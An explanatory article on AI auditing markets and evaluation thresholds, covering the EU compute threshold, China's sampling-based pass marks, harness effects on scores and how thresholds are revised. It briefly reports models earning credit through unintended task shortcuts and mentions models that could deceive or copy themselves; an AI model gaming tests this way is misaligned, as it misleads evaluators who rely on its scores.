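# Third-party AI auditing markets and regulator-set evaluation thresholds

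## What an audit, a standard and a threshold are

In third-party AI auditing, private bodies examine AI systems they had no part in building, and the companies that train those systems. This is one of two broad ways a government can find out whether a system is safe enough to use. The other is to have public officials write the tests and set the result a system must reach. Aviation, company accounting and food production have had outside checks of one kind or the other for decades, but such checks are newer in AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) observes that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, corporate financial statements or food supply chains.

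Writers on AI auditing do not yet agree on terms. For example, *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) prefers "assurance" to "audit" for the examination of a whole system and the process behind it, arguing that "audit" suggests punishment after the fact. The older fields of testing and inspection have a settled vocabulary, set out in the ISO/IEC international standard *Conformity assessment* (2020), and much of it applies to AI.

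### From a safety claim to a decision

Suppose a fictional company, Northway, has trained a model named Heron. Northway is the developer, the company that trains the AI system being examined. It wants to sell Heron as an assistant for network administrators and makes the safety claim that Heron cannot break into a defended company network on its own.

To test that, a tester builds forty simulated company networks, gives Heron the usual hacking tools and a fixed budget for each attempt, and counts the break-ins. This is an evaluation, a test or study that measures what an AI system can do or how well its safeguards work. Safeguards are the filters, monitors and blocks that a developer places around a model.

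The right test depends on the claim. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) sorts the claims that evaluators usually test into capability, safeguards and comparison. Northway's claim is about capability, so the tester should give Heron the strongest set-up that a skilled user could plausibly assemble. If Northway had claimed that Heron's filters would stop a criminal, the tester would have to attack the filters as a determined criminal would. If it had claimed that Heron is less dangerous than a rival's model, the tester would have to give both models the same tasks, scoring and budget.

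The test yields a measurement, for example that Heron gets into 3 of the 40 networks, or 7.5%. Even a count like this involves judgement, because a model can get credit for a task without completing it as intended. OpenAI cites a case from METR, a research organization that estimates the length of task, in human working time, that an AI agent can complete. METR's first analysis of GPT-5.4's results gave an estimate of roughly 13 hours. Reviewers then found that some of the model's successes relied on shortcuts the task designers had not intended, and excluding those successes lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. Both estimates came from the same runs, so a reader needs to know which successes the tester excluded and why.

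Judging whether a figure of 7.5% is good or bad requires a standard. ISO/IEC call this a "specified requirement" and define it as a "need or expectation that is stated", which can be detailed or general. If the requirement is that a model may break into no more than 4 of the 40 networks (10%), Heron passes with 7.5%.

An audit is an outside examination of a developer's systems, practices or safety claims against a stated standard. It can include evaluations but usually covers more. An auditor at Northway might check whether the company runs the monitoring it describes, who can copy the model's files, how staff use Heron inside the company before release, and what happened the last time the safety team objected to a launch date. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover the whole company because a model can do harm even if its developer never offers it to the public.

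Under the ISO/IEC definition, someone must set the requirements before the audit begins, but it need not be the auditor. Brundage and colleagues point out that an auditor can hold a company to its own policies, the law or its industry's best practice. That choice limits how useful the audit can be. An auditor could fully confirm their example of a trivial claim, "we thought about safety before deploying this system", without learning anything useful.

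The last step is to decide whether to release Heron, delay it, add safeguards or restrict who may use it. A test result is binding only if a law, a contract or the developer's own policy attaches a consequence to it.

Northway could carry out all of these steps itself, and without outside pressure it probably would. An auditor could also design and run the test, interpret the count and compare it with the requirement. An auditor is a private body, for profit or not, that evaluates or audits systems it did not build. A state evaluator, a government body that tests AI systems itself, such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), could do the same work. A regulator could set the requirement and make a decision with legal force.

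"Third party" has a stricter meaning in ISO/IEC's usage than in writing about AI. For ISO/IEC, a third party is independent of whoever provides the object and has no interest in it as a user. Regulators who enforce laws that protect consumers and the public count as second parties because they represent the users. A consultant who works on the developer's behalf and under its control counts as a first party, just as Northway's own staff would. Brundage and colleagues, by contrast, include government testers among third parties. They cite the British and American state evaluators as evidence that outside testing works, because both found safety problems before release that the developers then fixed.

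### The harness

Besides the forty networks, Heron's test needs a harness, which is the set of tools, prompts, memory and budget that a tester puts around a model during an evaluation. A model by itself only takes in and produces text, so it can't attack a network without a harness. The word comes from software testing, where, according to *What makes a harness a harness* (2026), it meant the scripts and stand-in components that let engineers run code under controlled conditions. Whoever builds the harness chooses what text the model sees at each step, how its commands reach the tools, what happens after an error, how to shorten the record of a long attempt, and when to stop.

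Those choices affect scores. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks. The model scored 45.9% in a standardized harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, its developer's own coding tool. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) found a smaller effect in a controlled comparison across two recent models. The harness changed the pass rate by at most 8 percentage points, though it changed the use of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) by a factor of 40. Performance also improved with a larger token budget in an AISI test of hacking ability that OpenAI cites. It rose by up to 59% when the testers raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, and was still rising at 100 million.

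Suppose a second tester runs Heron on the same forty networks with ten times the budget and a better way of keeping notes during a long attempt. Heron gets into 6 of them, or 15%, and fails, although neither the model nor the requirement has changed. A rule that names a score but no harness therefore leaves the tester some freedom to choose the verdict, at least for systems near the threshold. Fixing the harness makes results comparable, but it can understate what the model would do with better tools. For this reason, OpenAI advises testers to describe a score that is still rising as a lower bound. OpenAI has a stake in this, since outside evaluators test its models and it asks them to use its Codex tool for at least a baseline run. Its incentives are mixed, because a stronger harness makes a model look both more dangerous and more capable.

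### Three things called "thresholds"

Discussions of AI regulation use "threshold" for at least three different things, and a good deal of confusion follows.

A coverage threshold is a set amount of something, such as training compute or revenue, that determines which models or developers a rule applies to. For example, *Article 51* of the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (elementary steps of arithmetic). Such a model is classified as having "systemic risk", and its developer has further duties. If Northway used 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train Heron, Heron is over the threshold. The threshold doesn't determine whether a model is safe. The European Commission can also decide to place a model in the class if it finds equivalent capabilities or impact.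 *Recital 111* of the Act describes the compute figure as an "initial threshold" that leads to a presumption.

Compute serves here as a proxy for risk. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call it a very imperfect proxy and would use it only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Its advantage is that developers can easily measure it, and even forecast it, early in development, before there is a finished model to test.

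A pass mark is the test result that a system must reach to be accepted, such as "no more than 4 break-ins on the 40 networks". The capability thresholds in AI companies' own safety policies are similar, but a model that crosses one needs stronger safeguards before the company goes ahead, so a "fail" may mean more work rather than a ban. Koessler and colleagues consider capabilities a better proxy for risk than compute, and easier to evaluate than risk itself.

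An outcome standard sets how safe the result must be and leaves the method of testing open. American aviation's standard is that failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Koessler and colleagues also report two levels in British nuclear regulation. A risk of death to a member of the public is "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. An outcome standard for Heron might require that its release not raise the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack by more than a tenth of a percentage point.

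That last sentence is much harder to check than to write. Suppose that Heron had failed to break into any of the forty networks, and that the forty are a fair sample of networks of that kind. A model with a true success rate of 7% would still score zero about one time in twenty (0.93<sup>40</sup> ≈ 0.055), so a score of zero cannot rule out a rate of that size. To turn a success rate into a yearly chance of disaster, somebody must also estimate how many criminals would use Heron, what they could have done without it, and how well real companies defend themselves.

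Koessler and colleagues propose working in the opposite direction. A regulator or company first decides how much risk is acceptable. Analysts then model how an AI system's abilities could lead to harm, estimate the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit, and set the capability threshold there. Day-to-day decisions rest mainly on capability tests. Modelling how harm could occur is the weakest step, because estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge this, so they want risk limits to inform the capability thresholds without fixing them mechanically.

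### Three arrangements and one question

Governments can distribute these jobs in several ways. Three arrangements are worth separating, though a country can combine them.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the test | Who pays | Who acts on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The regulator writes the test and the pass mark | The regulator, perhaps with a state evaluator | The state, or the developer through fees | The regulator, with whatever legal powers it has |
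| Developers hire auditors who use their own methods | The auditor, within the scope that the contract allows | The developer | The developer; also customers, insurers and investors, if they see the report |
| The government sets the outcome and licenses auditors to test for it | The licensed auditor | The developer, which must buy from a licensed auditor | The auditor, towards the developer; the government, towards the auditor |

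The hired auditor is closest to current practice. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers who share non-public information with outside assessors usually do so under individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessments.

The idea of a licensed auditor comes from *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, who works at the AI developer Anthropic. In their scheme, elected governments decide what counts as safe enough, and private firms compete to find the best way of achieving it. The required outcome can be a measured quantity, such as how often a bank's system approves fraudulent transactions, or a principle, such as a "reasonably low" rate of accidents among self-driving cars. The licensed firms write requirements, monitor developers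 and penalize violations, while the government checks whether the firms are achieving the outcome. Under a California law of September 2026, a state agency designates private assessors called independent verification organizations (IVOs); the law's text is in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026).

The arrangements differ in who examines the system, what tools and access they have, and who pays them. Heron, for example, breaks into 3 networks on a small budget and 6 on a large one. A customer may have found a way of prompting it that would raise the count to 12. Northway's engineers may have switched off a monitor in the spring because it slowed the product down, and never switched it back on. For each such fact, we can ask whether anyone under a given arrangement would have the access, skill and incentive to discover it. We must also ask whether they would report it truthfully to whoever decides on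 Heron's release, even if the party paying them would not welcome it. The decision-maker won't learn that the monitor is off if an inspector never looks at it, or if an auditor sees that it is off and leaves this out of the report. Fixing the first problem requires giving the inspector better access or more skill, while fixing the second requires giving the auditor a reason to be honest.

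## How a regulator sets a threshold

A regulator that doesn't want to depend on a hired auditor's honesty can write the test itself. It has to name the harm it wants to prevent, choose a measurable proxy for it, pick the number at which the rule takes effect, specify the test and the sample, and attach a legal consequence to the result.

A regulator's threshold depends largely on what it chooses to measure. The number of times Heron breaks into simulated networks is a fairly direct measure of the harm. The computing power used to train Heron is much less direct but easier to find out. The European Union based its rule for the most advanced models on computing power, while China based its rule for chatbots and similar services on samples of their answers.

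### The EU's compute threshold

The AI Act names "systemic risk" as the harm. This is a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models, with a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or their effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Nobody can measure this risk directly, so the Act uses "high-impact capabilities" as a proxy, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

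Lawmakers had a practical reason to choose compute. In Recital 111 of the Act, they call it "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" and note that people may understand a model's full abilities better once it is on the market. The compute figure is available much earlier. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add that training compute is typically proportional to the number of a model's parameters (its adjustable internal values) multiplied by the number of training examples. One figure therefore reflects both model size and the amount of data. The Commission made that argument for a lower threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> operations, which it uses to judge whether a model is general-purpose, and it conceded there that compute is an "imperfect proxy".

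The Commission seems to have chosen the numbers by looking at which models would fall on each side. The 10<sup>25</sup> threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models, which came from a handful of companies at the time, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). The Commission changed its proposed value for the lower threshold after a public consultation. Its list of examples had included several models below 10<sup>23</sup>, but academic groups and research non-profits had trained them, and the Commission decided that they were not typical of the models the Act should cover. This is a reasonable way to set a threshold around a known group of models, but it involves no estimate of how much harm a model at the threshold could do.

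Suppose Northway is planning the training run for Heron. The Commission expects Northway to estimate the total compute before the run begins, including compute for synthetic data and later fine-tuning. Northway estimates 4.0 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, it must then notify the Commission within two weeks. The notification should give the figure to two significant digits and explain how Northway reached it. Once Heron meets the threshold, Northway has to evaluate it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A separate code of practice describes ways to meet these duties. If Northway fails to notify, the Commission can put Heron in the class anyway and may fine the company. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send Northway its preliminary findings and let it reply, under procedural rules published on EUR-Lex,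 the EU's law database.

Northway can contest the presumption, but the burden of proof is on the company and the law treats success as an exception. Northway would have to show that Heron is not among the most advanced models, for example with actual or forecast benchmark scores. The European Commission asks whether such arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question. It also considers how far the model is above the threshold, so Northway would have a harder case than the developer of a model at 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Northway can't rebut the presumption by arguing that its filters make Heron safe, because in the Commission's view a model with good safeguards still poses risks that the developer has to keep assessing and mitigating. Northway's duties continue while the Commission considers the case.

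The Commission can also add models that fall below the threshold but should be covered. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, and it considers factors such as the model's number of users, autonomy and access to tools. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

### Is compute a good enough proxy?

The case for using compute rests on scaling laws, the observed tendency of models trained with more compute to perform better. Critics accept this tendency but point to exceptions. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), some high-compute models may be of little concern while some low-compute models could be dangerous, and better algorithms gradually reduce the compute needed to reach a given ability. The Commission's guidelines include an example of a harmless high-compute model. A model that can only transcribe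 speech isn't general-purpose, even if its training took 10<sup>24</sup> operations, ten times the lower threshold.

A threshold based on training compute also doesn't account for improvements from a better harness or a larger budget. Heron's second tester achieved twice as many break-ins with the model as the first did, although its training compute had not changed.

The figure is also hard for an outsider to check. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a report for the Commission's research centre, describes two ways of estimating training compute, one from the hardware and one from the model's parameters. Both have limits, especially for complex architectures. The report also discusses how difficult it is to verify the training runs developers declare and to detect undeclared ones.

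Defenders of compute thresholds reply that the threshold only selects which models to examine. *Training Compute Thresholds* recommends using compute as an initial filter, much as Koessler and colleagues do.

Treating the threshold as an initial filter is a good answer to the complaint that it captures harmless models, since their developers face only some paperwork and testing and can seek an exemption. It is a weaker answer to the complaint that dangerous models fall below the threshold, because those models then miss the examination that might reveal the danger. The Commission can designate such models, but only if somebody notices them, perhaps after release. The EU threshold is also somewhat more than a filter, since the duties apply before the Commission has examined anything.

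A regulator can narrow a compute threshold by adding a second criterion. Anthropic (2026), in its *Advanced AI Framework*, proposes to cover developers that train models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. This would spare small companies the burden, but it would also exempt a small company with a dangerous model. Anthropic, which is the kind of developer the rule would cover, concedes that the compute needed for dangerous models may fall and that a threshold based on capabilities may then make sense.

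### China's pass marks

China's rule includes a pass mark. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published the first version, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China then issued a national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), numbered GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. Both documents list 31 types of harm. Eight concern violations of "socialist core values", such as incitement to subvert state power and the promotion of terrorism, and nine concern discrimination. The other fourteen include breaches of trade secrets, defamation and, for services such as medical advice, seriously inaccurate content.

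The developer builds a bank of test questions that covers all 31 types of harm, then puts a random sample of them to the model. At least 90% of the answers must contain none of the harms. Two more banks test refusals, one with questions the model should refuse and one with questions it should answer, including questions about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". Without the questions it should answer, a model could get a perfect safety score by refusing everything.

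| Test | Minimum size of bank | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of answers | 2,000 questions | 1,000, checked by people; 1,000, checked by software | At least 90% clean in each check |
| Questions to refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions to answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The main question bank needs at least 50 questions for each of the 17 political and discrimination harms and at least 20 for each of the rest. The developer should update it at least monthly. When people check a random sample of at least 4,000 training data items, at least 96% must be clean.

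The figures are the same in both versions, but their status differs. The 2024 document sets out the sample sizes and required rates in its main text, though the size of the question bank is a recommendation. The 2025 standard has only the 90% mark for safe answers in its main text and puts the other figures in the table in an appendix of reference methods.

Under the 2024 document, the developer could do the assessment itself or hire an outside agency, and then submitted the report when it registered its service with the authorities. An in-house report needed the signatures of those responsible, including the company's legal representative. A developer that missed a requirement could explain why, or show that another measure had the same effect, and the report's conclusion would then be that the requirements were "partially met". Neither version has a state examiner set and mark a test, and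 the legal force comes from the registration procedure. CSET, the research centre at Georgetown University that translated the 2025 standard, considers it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given the fierce competition in China's AI industry.

The developer also writes the test questions. The rules specify how many there must be and which harms they must cover, but leave the developer some room to make the test easy.

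### What a thousand answers can show

Suppose a model's true rate of clean answers is 89%, so it should fail. In a random sample of 1,000 answers, we expect 890 to be clean, with a standard deviation, or typical variation due to chance, of √(1,000 × 0.89 × 0.11) ≈ 9.9. The model needs 900 clean answers to pass, which is about one standard deviation above the expected count, so it passes about 17% of the time. A model with a true rate of 91% should pass, but it fails about 12% of the time.

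Those figures are for a single check, and China's standard has two, one by people and one by software. If each used a fresh sample and both judged answers the same way, the 89% model would pass both about 3% of the time, while the 91% model would fail at least one about 23% of the time. But if a developer could run a single check five times and submit the best result, the 89% model would pass about 60% of the time.

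The questions are not a fair sample of what users will ask, although the calculation assumes they are. The calculation also doesn't measure how failures are distributed across topics. A bank of 2,000 questions might contain only 20 about trade secrets, and a sample of 1,000 would include about 10 of them. A model that revealed a trade secret every time would lose about one percentage point and could still pass comfortably.

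Rare harms are even harder to rule out. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. When a tester sees no failures, the usual 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance drops to 5%, which is about 3/*n* for large *n*. A thousand trials without a failure are therefore consistent with a failure rate as high as 0.3%. At that rate, a service that answers ten million questions a day would give 30,000 bad answers daily.

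To bring the bound down to one in a million, the tester needs three million trials without a failure. A person checking one trial a minute would need 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work. The trials would still only cover ordinary use, because a criminal who wants help with a weapon keeps trying until something works rather than picking questions at random.

This may partly explain why the 2024 Chinese document has no pass mark for the most extreme risks. TC260 instead told developers to "pay close attention" to models that could deceive people, copy themselves or help create biological weapons.

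### Which mistake costs more

A regulator can't avoid mistakes near the line, but it can choose which kind to make more often. A false pass lets an unacceptable system through, and a false fail blocks an acceptable one. Let *q* be the probability that a system is unacceptable, given its test result. Passing it has an expected cost of *q* times the cost of a false pass, and failing it has an expected cost of (1 − *q*) times the cost of a false fail. The regulator should pass the system only if

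*q* < cost of a false fail / (cost of a false fail + cost of a false pass).

If both mistakes are equally costly, the limit is 50%. If a false pass is 19 times as costly, the limit is 5%.

To set a pass mark, suppose that half of all systems have a true rate of 89% and half have 91%, and that only those at 91% are acceptable. A system that scores exactly 900 out of 1,000 is about equally likely to be either, so the mark should be roughly 900 if wrongly passing a system is as bad as wrongly failing one. If wrongly passing one is 19 times as bad, the mark should rise to 914. The table shows the consequences for a single check.

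| Answers sampled | Pass mark | 89% system passes | 91% system fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | 17% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 914 | Under 1% | 65% |
| 4,000 | 3,600 | 2% | 1% |

The stricter mark almost eliminates false passes but blocks most of the acceptable systems. Developers could respond by building in a margin, since a system with a true rate of 93% would fail the stricter mark only about 2% of the time. A larger sample reduces both kinds of error but requires more testing.

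The hard part in practice is estimating how much harm each kind of error would do. A chatbot that insults someone and a model that helps to shut down a hospital's network call for different trade-offs between missed harms and false alarms, but a single 90% mark for 31 harms gives every bad answer the same weight. A coverage threshold, which determines which models are examined, should usually be lower than a pass mark. Examining a harmless model wastes some money, while blocking it deprives people of a useful product, so a regulator can accept many more false alarms at the coverage stage.

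### The American tests and the case for a public number

The United States has voluntary tests of AI models' hacking ability. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that lets developers give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence*. The order told the National Security Agency and other agencies to work with developers on standards for which models qualify.

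A White House official announced on 3 August that the government had finalized its voluntary AI safety tests, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. The official did not immediately explain what metrics the government would use or how it would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The White House also did not release the framework document or say when companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*).

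The government had named a harm and arranged for access, but on the day of the announcement outsiders could not tell whether there was a pass mark. A voluntary scheme also doesn't by itself oblige a company to delay a release after a bad result. It makes sense to keep the individual tasks secret, because developers could otherwise train their models on them, but that reason doesn't apply to the pass mark or the rules for reporting results. The government could still learn a good deal about a model from the tests, but customers, investors and rival developers would learn very little from knowing that a company had taken part.

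The contrast helps explain the appeal of fixed, public thresholds, which are predictable. Northway can work out that Heron will exceed the EU's threshold before it spends anything on training, and budget for the extra duties. Fixed thresholds also make it harder for officials to favour one company over another. Anthropic's framework similarly proposes that an agency hold all models of equivalent capability to the same standard and let developers challenge its decisions in court.

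A published number can also make companies' results comparable, but only if they use the same harness and the same questions, or at least equally difficult ones. If Northway scores 94% on its own question bank and a rival scores 92% on a different one, we can't conclude that Northway's model is safer.

The last argument is that how much risk the public should bear is a political question, which even Hadfield and Clark's scheme leaves to elected governments. The European Parliament and the governments of the member states adopted the law that contains the 10<sup>25</sup> figure, so citizens at least know whom to hold responsible for it. But a threshold isn't democratic just because a state sets it. The harms in China's standard include political speech that the government wants to suppress, and the organizations that drafted it include Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek, which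 make generative AI services or the models behind them.

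## How thresholds and tests are updated

A legislature that writes a number into law also needs a way to change it, because AI tests and thresholds go out of date quickly. Between July 2025 and September 2026, the best score on one of the hardest mathematics tests for AI rose from about 5% to 97.6%. In the same period, the EU postponed some of its AI rules because the technical standards behind them weren't ready.

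### The routes and their speed

A new statute can change any part of a rule, but it needs a majority in the legislature. In June 2026 two members of the US House of Representatives, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, released a 269-page draft law on AI. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that they split it up because a single bill could have gone to as many as eight committees. By mid-September none of the pieces had reached the House floor, and Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow". Amending an existing law can be quicker. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed parts of the AI Act, took eight months from proposal to entry into force.

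Lawmakers can also let an executive body change specified parts of a law. In the EU, the Commission does this with a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months, or six if they extend the period. Article 51 of the AI Act provides for the Commission to amend the compute threshold this way as algorithms and hardware improve. The American counterpart is agency rulemaking, in which a department publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments and issues a final version. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a US House of Representatives bill in the Obernolte–Trahan package, would have the Commerce Department regulate the largest AI developers through such rules.

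Standards committees work out technical details that lawmakers leave open. For the AI Act, the Commission asks the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards, which their joint committee on AI drafts with delegations from each country. An agency can also publish guidance on how it interprets the law. This is the fastest route, but guidance can't change the law.

| Route | Example | Time |
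|---|---|---|
| New statute | AI Act, proposed in 2021 and published in July 2024 | About three years |
| Amending statute | Digital Omnibus, November 2025 to July 2026 | Eight months |
| Delegated act | EU rules on how the AI Act overlaps with product safety law, due by August 2027 | About a year allowed |
| Agency rulemaking | First rules under the FRONTIER Act, if it passes | 180 days allowed |
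| Standards committee | EU standards for high-risk AI, requested in May 2023 | Three years and five months to the first standard |
| Guidance | The Commission's guidelines on compute, from consultation to publication in 2025 | About three months |

### The late European standards

The AI Act has a separate set of rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help to choose job applicants or decide who gets credit. Those rules describe the required outcomes in broad terms. Andreas Splittgerber, a lawyer quoted in TechTarget's *EU AI Act compliance deadline is here* (2026), says the standards were supposed to give companies "a very clear list of how to comply". Once the EU has published a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, companies that follow it are legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements.

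In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write standards for the AI Act's high-risk rules by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. In October 2026 they published one standard, on quality management, while the rest were still in development, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing since updated. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, so companies would have had to meet them without the standards.

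The Commission proposed the Omnibus, now *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in November 2025. The regulation cites delays in preparing standards among its reasons. It moved the rules for uses such as hiring and credit to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, to August 2028. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. Companies that had risked waiting for a delay therefore avoided the early spending of those that had prepared on time.

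The Commission originally wanted to tie the new dates to the readiness of the standards. The rules would have applied earlier if the standards were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates. Lawmakers replaced this with fixed dates, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. Fixed dates are easier for companies to plan around, but under either version companies could have to comply before the standards are ready.

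General-purpose models such as Heron are even further from having standards. As of October 2026, the Commission had not asked for any. It points developers to the code of practice instead, but European Parliament Research notes that following the code doesn't give them a presumption of conformity.

Part of the time spent on writing standards goes into getting many countries and interests to agree, which may produce better standards. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether it does. According to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission told a complainant that the committee shares its minutes and list of participants only with those participants. In November 2026 the Ombudsman asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for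 AI*, 2026).

### How long a test lasts

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. When Epoch launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the 50 problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and Epoch declared the test saturated, meaning it could no longer distinguish between strong models, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The two scores aren't strictly comparable because Epoch corrected the test in June 2026, less than a year after its launch. Epoch had found errors in 42% of the problems across all FrontierMath tiers, and it replaced the original Tier 4 set with a corrected one of 43 problems. The corrections don't explain a rise of this size.

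Scores rose even faster on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments that people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported a best score of 0.5% around its launch in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Astra achieved that score with the foundation's standard harness. It scored 99.9% on the same day with a second harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory. If a regulator had required models to score "below 50% on ARC-AGI-3" in March, a model would have exceeded that limit in less than six months, and by September the regulator would also have had to specify which harness the rule meant.

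A test can also have errors that go unnoticed for a long time. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 software engineering problems, and for a while nearly every developer reported a score on it. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these, about 82 problems, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, as The Decoder reports in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. If those tests rejected every correct solution, even a perfect programmer could score only about 84% on the full set. The audit also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, so a very high score might partly reflect memorization.

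METR's measure of task length has reached a different limit. METR gives a model tasks that take skilled people from seconds to many hours, then fits a curve to find the length at which the model succeeds half the time. This works only if the model fails often enough on the longest tasks to show where the curve falls. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks. Its estimate for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was "at least 16 hours". A regulator could use that estimate to show that the model exceeds a 10-hour limit, but not to determine whether it exceeds a 40-hour limit.

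### Growth between two reviews

How often a regulator should review a threshold depends partly on how fast AI capabilities grow. Several estimates from 2026 suggest that the length of task AI models can complete doubles about every four months. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the UK AI Security Institute estimates 4.2 months, using a version of METR's measure that requires success 80% of the time. A doubling time of four months gives six doublings in two years, or 64-fold growth. If Heron could do hacking tasks that take a person one hour when the regulator set the threshold, a successor at a review two years later could do tasks that take a person 64 hours, or eight working days.

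Growth between reviews depends heavily on the doubling time. With METR's approximate figure of seven months for 2019–2025, growth over two years is about 11-fold. With its January 2026 estimate of 89 days for the period since 2024, it is almost 300-fold. With a yearly review and a doubling time of four months, it is 8-fold. These trends may not continue, but even the slowest would make a two-year-old capability threshold badly out of date.

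Compute thresholds also go out of date as algorithms improve. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. That is nearly a threefold fall each year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that the yearly fall was about fourfold. The table shows how much compute would be needed to match a model trained today with 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

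| Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute needed after two years |
|---|---|
| 1.8-fold (halving every 14 months) | 3.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 4-fold | 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| 5.3-fold (halving every 5 months) | 3.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> |

If the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls threefold a year, matching a model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take just more than the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> after two years, and would fall below it about a month later. Ho and colleagues' estimates are based on how well models predict text, so the trend for dangerous abilities could be faster or slower.

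### A threshold that can only go up

The FRONTIER Act would apply to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. (The exponent is garbled in the copy of the bill but correct in the June draft that the bill came from, the US House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026).) A developer of such a model would have heavier duties if, over the previous three years, it earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The heaviest duties, which include continuous assessment by a licensed auditor, would begin at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

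Section 3(f) of the FRONTIER Act requires an official in the Commerce Department to review these figures at least every two years, "determine whether an increase is warranted" and publish the reasons. The official may raise the figures by regulation, but Congress would have to pass another law to lower them. An increase cannot take effect until 180 days after the final regulation is published.

The same clause tells the official to choose the figures that best cover developers whose activities pose catastrophic risk and exclude others, taking into account "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Better algorithms are a reason to lower the compute figure. The official could therefore conclude that the right figure is now 10<sup>25</sup> and publish the evidence, but have no power to adopt it. The restriction would also matter for companies the bill already covers. Their safety frameworks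 must apply to each model above the compute figure, so if Northway replaced Heron with a more efficient and equally dangerous model below that figure, its framework might not have to cover the new model.

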